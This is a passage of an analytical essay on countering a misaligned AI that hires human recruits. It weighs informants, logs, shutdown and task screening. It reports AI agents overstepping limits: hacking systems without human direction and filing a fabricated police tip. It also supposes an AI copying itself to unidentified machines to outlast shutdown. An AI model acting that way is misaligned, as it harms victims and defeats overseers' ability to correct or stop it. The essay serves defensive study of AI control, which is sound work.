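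Keeping recruits ignorant doesn't protect the AI from false information either. Several tasks in the study required workers to telephone an organisation and report what they learned to a web address, where software apparently collected the answers. A worker who had no idea what the answers were for could still make them up, and so could the police. An AI that bases its plans on what recruits tell it therefore has to care whether they are honest.

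### What a controlled recruit could reveal

The existence of the operation may be the most important thing a recruit can reveal. He can also show investigators his instructions, the accounts that sent them and the source of his pay. Several errands together may point to a target, even if each means little by itself. The RentAHuman researchers noticed that a single automated system had posted seven tasks involving calls to the same public library, though each worker would have seen one request to make a phone call.

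A recruit can also tell investigators which messages are real. Mulligan imagines a country that hides its real telephone calls among ten times as many fakes. Someone who intercepts them all may be unable to pick out the real ones, but a human agent can identify them. If an AI sponsor produced many decoy messages, a recruit would know which instructions he had received and carried out.

The AI's own records would reveal far more. Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* describes how Snorre Fagerland, a security researcher, found about two dozen exposed installations of a platform that criminals were using to run AI agents. He could read one hacker's instructions, which were less than 100 Chinese characters long, and watch the agents work through more than 1,200 target websites. The human in charge had been careless, but no recruit at the edge of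 such an operation could have seen as much. Volunteers have also traced runaway agents through what they left on public websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

Controlled recruits may therefore be most useful for leading investigators to the records. Investigators can trace a payment to a broker, and an account to a company that a court can order to hand over its logs. If those logs include the AI's written reasoning, investigators could see whether it believed its recruits, as MI5 read the Abwehr's traffic to see whether it believed MI5's double agents. They might then keep the AI waiting for jobs that no one was going to do. But investigators with that much access might be able to switch the AI off, and they would need a good reason to leave it running.

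### Stopping a sponsor that nobody can arrest

Investigators may not realise at first that no human is directing the operation. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company alerted the FBI, but there turned out to be no human hacker, according to PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026). Police who work up from a recruit would expect to find a human handler.

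Several of the usual ways to exploit a double agent would then be useless. Begoum, for example, suggested telling the adversary's case officer that he had been fooled and inviting him to defect. An article in Lawfare points out that counterintelligence has so far concentrated on humans, and that AI models don't betray people for money or ideology. Threatening an AI with prison wouldn't work either, though the threat might frighten the people it hoped to recruit.

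This is less of a change than it seems, because Dylan Earl's handlers were also beyond the reach of the British police and could replace him through Telegram. An AI sponsor could be easier to stop in one respect, because it has to run on somebody's computers. Once Anthropic discovered the false Philadelphia tip, it shut down the testing process that had produced it. But *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) reports that the company took more than two months to notice, and Anthropic fully controlled those computers. If a misaligned AI had copied itself to machines that nobody had identified, closing its accounts and arresting its recruits would only slow it down.

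A delay could still be valuable. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) argues that the best time to intervene in an AI takeover is before the system has greatly accelerated AI research and become far more capable. The paper uses its takeover story as an illustration and describes it as unlikely. But if early warning matters most, the network calculation is discouraging. With ten recruits, the AI has only a 2% chance of having accepted someone the police control. The chance becomes high when it has hundreds, but by then it may have done much of what it wanted.

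### Where the views divide

People who disagree about how easily an AI's network could be penetrated may be imagining different kinds of network. A network of a few dozen well-chosen recruits who have worked for months is much harder to penetrate than one made up of a thousand strangers who answered an advert. Its members also know more, so one informer among them would do more damage.

A second disagreement is about which facts the AI could check that investigators couldn't fake. Investigators can supply documents and websites for an officer's cover, but they can't easily change every old photograph or the memories of every former neighbour. The AI's advantage depends on reaching that kind of evidence, and a more capable model would probably learn more from it. But if Hartwig and Bond are right that lies leave only weak signs in people's behaviour, greater intelligence will help much less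 in an interview.

Mulligan expects people to deliberately keep some facts from AI systems, such as how to switch them off, and thinks the old methods of secret communication would survive a loss of control over AI. Police could likewise keep their informants' names from AI systems, though the court breach suggests that the authorities don't yet keep all such secrets offline.

Researchers could test some of this without any crime. They could have an AI system hire consenting adults for harmless errands, with some of them secretly reporting to the researchers, and give human recruiters the same information for comparison. The study would have to count the honest workers each recruiter distrusted as well as the informers each caught. It should also include people who agreed to inform only after they were hired, since they are probably the hardest to detect. The researchers could publish the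 error rates but withhold the clues the system used, because those clues would help real criminals. Even if the AI did well, the study would not show how it would do against a police force with years of experience and real documents to hand out.

The claim that recruits know too little to matter is easier to test. Researchers could give experienced investigators the messages and payment records of one worker, then of ten, and ask them to work out the purpose of the job. If ten were usually enough, an AI would gain little by dividing the work among strangers who each knew one part.

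Marketplaces could also reduce the need for undercover work by screening tasks, which puts nobody in danger. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 tasks. The researchers judged only one of those 52 to be harmless. However, they wrote the rules after studying the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, and a careful employer could reword its adverts to avoid being flagged.

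### Who bears the risk

Informants face the greatest danger, as the cartel case shows. If an AI can pay someone to burn down a warehouse, it can also pay someone to attack an informant. An undercover officer has training, colleagues and some choice about the assignment. A recruit who took a $25 job and then got a visit from detectives has none of these, and he may agree to inform only because he fears prosecution.

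People who never inform are at risk too. In the screening example, more than nine in ten of the people the test flagged were genuine. An AI that merely stopped hiring flagged people would do them little harm, but if it threatened or attacked them, most of its victims would never have spoken to the police.

Krook illustrates a legal problem with an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave some of it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, who didn't know about the poison. When an AI does the planning, there may be no guilty person directing the innocent one. Krook calls this a responsibility gap and proposes, among other things, that hired workers should sometimes be liable for well-known risks even if they intended no crime.

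That might make people more careful about anonymous jobs. It could also keep a worker who becomes suspicious from coming forward, because he would have to confess his own part. Existing law already allows punishment of people who suspect a crime and deliberately avoid asking questions. If investigators depend on recruits who change their minds, those recruits need to know that they can go to the police without being charged for errands they believed were harmless.
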